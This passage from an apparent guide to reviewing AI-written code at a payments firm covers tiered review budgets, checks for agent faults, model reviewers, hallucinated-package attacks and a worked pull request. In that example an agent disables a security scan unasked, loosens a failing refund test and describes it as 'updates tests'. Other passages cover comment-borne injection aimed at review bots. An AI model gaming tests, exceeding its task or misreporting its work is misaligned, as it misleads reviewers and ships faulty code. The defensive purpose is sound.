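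The payments firm can estimate its own review workload. Suppose ten developers share one project and review each other's work. The monthly figures from He and colleagues work out to about 5 changes per developer per week before AI and 10 afterwards. Suppose also that a careful review took 30 minutes when the median change had 35 lines, and that review time is proportional to the number of lines changed.

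- Before: 10 developers × 5 changes × 30 minutes = 25 hours a week, or 2.5 hours each.
- Twice as many changes of the old size: 10 × 10 × 30 minutes = 50 hours, or 5 hours each.
- Twice as many changes of the new size: 10 × 10 × 52 minutes = 87 hours, or 8.7 hours each.

The last figure is more than a full working day per developer every week. If the firm can spare four hours per developer, it has 40 hours for 100 changes. Sharing that time equally gives each change 24 of the 52 minutes it needs, whether it is the refund code or a corrected spelling mistake. The 30 minutes for careful review is a guess, but the total would still exceed 40 hours if it took half as long.

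### Setting the depth by what a change touches

The firm can't give every change a full review, so it spends the 40 hours unequally.

| What the change touches | Changes a week | Human review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, logins, permissions, customer data, build files, agent settings | 10 | Two people, an hour each | 20 |
| Other application code | 40 | One person, 25 minutes | about 17 |
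| Wording, page layout, internal reports, added tests | 50 | One person, 4 minutes | about 3 |

In four minutes, a person can confirm that the automatic checks passed and that the change affects only wording, but can't find a well-hidden flaw. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. OWASP says no generated code should be used until a person has reviewed and approved it. The payments firm stays closer to OWASP, because its definition of merged code requires review by someone other than the person who asked for the code, and keeping that rule is well worth three hours a week.

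An attacker who knows the table will aim for the bottom row, so software must choose the row based on the files that changed, never on the agent's description. A change that includes even one sensitive file goes in the top row. File locations can be misleading, because a function that displays amounts may be stored with the page layout even though the refund code also uses it. The firm's build tool can list dependencies, and anything the payment code depends on belongs in the top row. A change from a session that had read a stranger's text moves up one row, whichever files it includes.

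Coding agents may follow what they read in documentation, so the firm treats rules files as agent settings and puts README files in the middle row. Each week someone fully reviews two randomly chosen changes from the bottom row. This takes just under two hours and gives the firm an idea of what the four-minute reviews miss.

### Faults that agents introduce

People also make the mistakes in the next table, but agents make some of them for reasons human reviewers don't expect. OWASP describes the mistakes and most of the remedies but doesn't measure how often the mistakes happen.

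| Fault | Automatic check | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Edits outside the request | Flag every changed file outside the folders that the developer named for the task | Asks why each extra file had to change, and sends unrelated edits back |
| Deleted or weakened tests | Run the old tests on the new code; count the tests and assertions that disappeared | Reads the changed tests before the code |
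| Changed build files | Block the merge until the owner of the build files approves | Looks for new downloads, network connections and shell commands |
| A summary that doesn't match the change | Print version control's own list of changed files above the summary | Reads the changed lines first, then checks the summary against them |
| Invisible characters | Reject characters that have no width or that reverse the direction of text | Nothing, unless the project needs such characters |

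OWASP calls edits outside the request the most common review failure with coding agents. Reviewers concentrate on the change they expected and skim the rest. An agent asked to correct a date format may also update a list of packages, reformat thirty files and adjust an unrelated test. Even when these extra edits are harmless, they make the few lines that matter harder to spot.

There is some evidence that focused changes are also more often correct. Wang and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts to repair bugs in public projects. In 45 pairs, only one of the two attempts changed a single file, and in 42 of those it was the successful one. In 37 of 38 pairs, the successful attempt changed the program but not its tests or documentation. Small changes suit bug repairs better than new features, so the firm shouldn't reject every large patch, but it can reasonably ask the agent to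 split one up.

Weakened tests are harder to notice because the results look better than before. A test passes only if its assertions, which are statements about the code's behaviour, are true. Suppose an assertion requires a refund to equal 50.00 and the new code returns 49.99. An agent told to make the tests pass can correct the code, but it can also make the test run pass by deleting the test, changing the assertion to require only that the refund exists, or replacing the refund function with a dummy that always returns 50.00.

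Running the old tests on the new code exposes all three. Some old tests should fail because the developer asked for different behaviour, and a person then decides whether each failure matches the request. The firm can also run the new tests on the old code. A test written for a bug ought to fail there, since the bug is still present. If it passes on both versions, it isn't evidence that the repair works. OWASP recommends that people write the tests for logins, permissions and encryption.

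Build files deserve attention because a build server runs them with secrets that the agent never had. The firm's agent can only propose changes to these files, and must do so in a separate pull request so that reviewers don't approve a build change as part of a feature. A proposal that uses an external component must name one exact version, as with model files and kits.

### Model reviewers

At the company He and colleagues studied, AI review covered more pull requests than human review within months of the productivity target. AI review is attractive because a model can read all 100 changes a week, including the 50 that get four minutes from a person, without getting tired. But coverage doesn't measure how many flaws the model finds, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate AI reviewers.

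*AutoBaxBuilder* offers a useful measurement of a related method. Its purpose is to build security benchmarks, but to do so it has a model, GPT-5, find flaws in working programs and prove them:

1. The model reads the description of an application and several finished versions of it, and lists likely flaws.
2. It writes an attack for each flaw and runs it against one version.
3. It then repairs the flaw in that version, or introduces it if the version was safe.
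4. The pipeline keeps the attack only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the repaired one.

The model's attacks marked programs as insecure more than twice as often as the attacks that experts had written for BaxBench. People checked all 71 attacks and found one that was unsound. Among 2,227 working programs, the model's attacks missed 164 that the experts' attacks had caught, mostly because they didn't test whether passwords were stored in readable form. The pipeline had usually identified the missed flaws but discarded them while refining its attacks.

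These results come from small, self-contained applications, and the pipeline took about two hours for each scenario. Attacks that try to overload a server often gave false alarms, in the experts' set as well as the model's, so the researchers left them out of the main results. A review bot that reads a patch for thirty seconds and comments on it will probably do much worse. The design is still worth copying because an attack that works in the sandbox shows that the code is vulnerable, whichever model wrote the attack, while a comment that a line "may be vulnerable" leaves a person to decide.

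The main argument against model reviewers is that they may share the author model's blind spots. An agent that missed cross-site scripting while writing a page may miss it again in review. Veracode's average of 15% covers many models, so different models tend to write the same flaws, and using another provider's model helps only partly. But reviewing is a somewhat different task from writing. Veracode distinguishes recognising an insecure pattern from choosing the secure alternative when nobody has asked about security. A reviewing model is asked about security directly, so it could well do better than the author. The firm therefore gives its model reviewer a list of named flaws, starting with the two at the bottom of Veracode's table, and asks for an attack that exploits each one.

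A model reviewer also reads text that an attacker may have written, such as a code comment saying that the security team has already approved the file and that automated reviewers should skip it. The comment could contain characters that people can't see, which is one reason to reject those characters before the model runs. Like the review job for the open-source library, the firm's model reviewer has no credentials, and its code has no network access.

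Isolation doesn't stop a hidden comment from changing the model reviewer's verdict, so the firm limits the reviewer's authority. The reviewer may add findings, and a finding may move a change to a higher row in the depth table, but the reviewer may not approve a change or move it to a lower row. A successful injection can therefore suppress a warning but can't approve the change.

Reviewers may still check less carefully when the bot finds nothing. At the company He and colleagues studied, human reviewers' written comments became rarer as automated reviews spread, although the growing volume alone could explain that. For changes in the top row, the firm shows the model's findings only after both reviewers have recorded their own.

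### Invented package names

When a model suggests a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails and the developer notices. An attacker can turn the mistake into a break-in:

1. He asks several popular models ordinary programming questions and collects the packages they recommend.
2. He checks the names against the public registry and keeps those that nobody has registered.
3. He registers one and uploads a package under that name. It may even do what the name promises, but its installation script steals passwords.
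4. Some weeks later, a developer's agent suggests the same name. The installation now succeeds, and the script runs.

Publishing a malicious package under a name that models invent works only if models invent the same name repeatedly. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) collected 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. About 43% of the names appeared in all ten reruns, and 39% appeared in none.

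The models in that study are much older than those in use in late 2026, so the rates may have changed a great deal. Unlike those models, agents run the installation and see the error, which often leads them to another package. That correction stops working once an attacker has registered the invented name. Even a low rate would leave attackers with targets, since a popular model that repeatedly invents the same package name can suggest it to every developer who asks a similar question.

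OWASP recommends checking that a suggested package exists, how old it is, how many people download it and who maintains it. Existence is the weakest check, because a package registered by an attacker also passes it. Download counts can be faked, as happened with the most popular malicious skill in the ClawHavoc campaign. Age is better evidence, and a program can enforce a minimum age before every installation. OWASP suggests being suspicious of packages less than 30 days old. An attacker can wait a month, but the registry or a researcher may find the package in the meantime.

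The payments firm's mirror of vetted packages protects better than any of these checks, because it doesn't include packages whose names a model invented, even if an attacker has registered those names elsewhere. Developers can request a missing package, and whoever handles the request first asks whether a package already on the mirror does the same job. The analysts' open-weight model may invent package names more often, but its closed sandbox can't download anything.

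Real packages can also be a problem, because a model may suggest a version that was current when its training data was collected but has since turned out to have a flaw. The firm's pipeline compares every package in a change with public lists of known flaws and blocks the merge if it finds a match. It repeats the comparison every night for merged code, because new flaws appear on the lists after the review.

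### Owners and records

Every merged change at the firm has a named owner, usually the developer who asked for it. She is responsible for its correctness and for fixing it if it fails. OWASP doesn't accept "the AI wrote it" as an excuse. If she leaves, her manager assigns her code to someone else.

Agents make it easy for developers to change unfamiliar code, but it is hard to take responsibility for a change without knowing the code around it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of open-source pull requests written by people together with AI came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Projects closed most such pull requests without an explicit review. They also approved these contributions faster, and with less scrutiny, when the author had little ownership of the code, while purely human pull requests showed the reverse pattern. Projects may have given newcomers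 easier tasks, which would explain some of the speed, but the result is a reason not to let the author's confidence influence the decision. At the payments firm, one reviewer of every top-row change must own the code it touches. Before approving the change, that reviewer asks the author to explain it without the agent's summary, and withholds approval if the author can't.

The firm also records how each change came about. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its period, and describes this as a minimum, since much AI use leaves no trace. Labels that developers add by hand would have the same gap, particularly if a label means a slower review. The agent program therefore writes the record itself:

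- the developer's request and the session's number and trust level;
- the exact versions of the model and the agent program;
- the packages that the change adds or updates;
- the results of every automatic check, including failures that the agent later repaired;
- the names of the owner and the reviewers, and the hash of the version they approved.

Software can't record which model wrote the code that a developer copies from a chat window, so all changes go through the same checks whether or not they have a record. If somebody later finds a trigger that makes a particular model version write insecure code, the firm can list the recorded code from that version and review it again.

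### One pull request through every gate

A developer asks the coding agent to change the refund page to show each merchant's own reference number. The agent has read files only from the firm's repository, so its session runs at scoped access.

1. **Packages.** The agent tries to install a package called `merchant-reference`. The mirror doesn't have it, and nobody at the firm has heard of it. The agent writes a ten-line function instead, and the failed request goes into the record.

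2. **Leaving the sandbox.** The credential broker pushes the branch. The agent's summary reads "Adds the merchant reference to the refund page and updates tests." The agent program attaches the record.

3. **Scope and depth.** Version control lists five changed files, one of which belongs to the refund code, so the change goes to the top row. Another is a build file, where the agent has switched off a slow security scan. The developer didn't ask for that. The check blocks the pull request until she removes the edit, which she does without proposing it separately.

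4. **Tests.** The pipeline runs the old tests on the new code, and one fails. A refund of 10.00 across three items now adds up to 9.99. The agent had replaced a rounding function while adding the reference, and had then loosened the test so that it accepted any amount above zero. The developer restores both. The summary had described this as updating tests.

5. **Scanner and model reviewer.** The code scanner reports nothing. The model reviewer suspects cross-site scripting and writes a reference number that contains a small script. In a copy of the application inside the sandbox, the script runs in the browser as soon as the refund page opens. The agent corrects the page, the attack fails, and the developer keeps the attack as a permanent test.

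6. **Human review.** One reviewer owns the refund code. He reads the tests, then the changed lines, and the summary last. He notices that the application also writes the reference to its log exactly as the merchant typed it, so a merchant could insert a line break and add a false entry. Neither the scanner nor the model had reported this. The other reviewer asks what happens to refunds made before the new field existed. She tries one, and the page shows an error.

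7. **Approval.** The developer repairs both faults with the agent's help. Her changes produce a new hash, which cancels the approvals that the reviewers had begun to record, and the automatic checks run again. Both reviewers then read the final version, and the owner of the refund code asks the developer to explain how the rounding works. She can, and both approve.

8. **Release.** The change is now at the merged level. The firm first turns it on for twenty merchants and keeps the previous version ready. The developer watches the refund totals for two days before everyone gets the new page.

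The agent wrote the original change in eleven minutes. The two reviewers each spent a little over an hour on the review, mostly on the log and the rounding.
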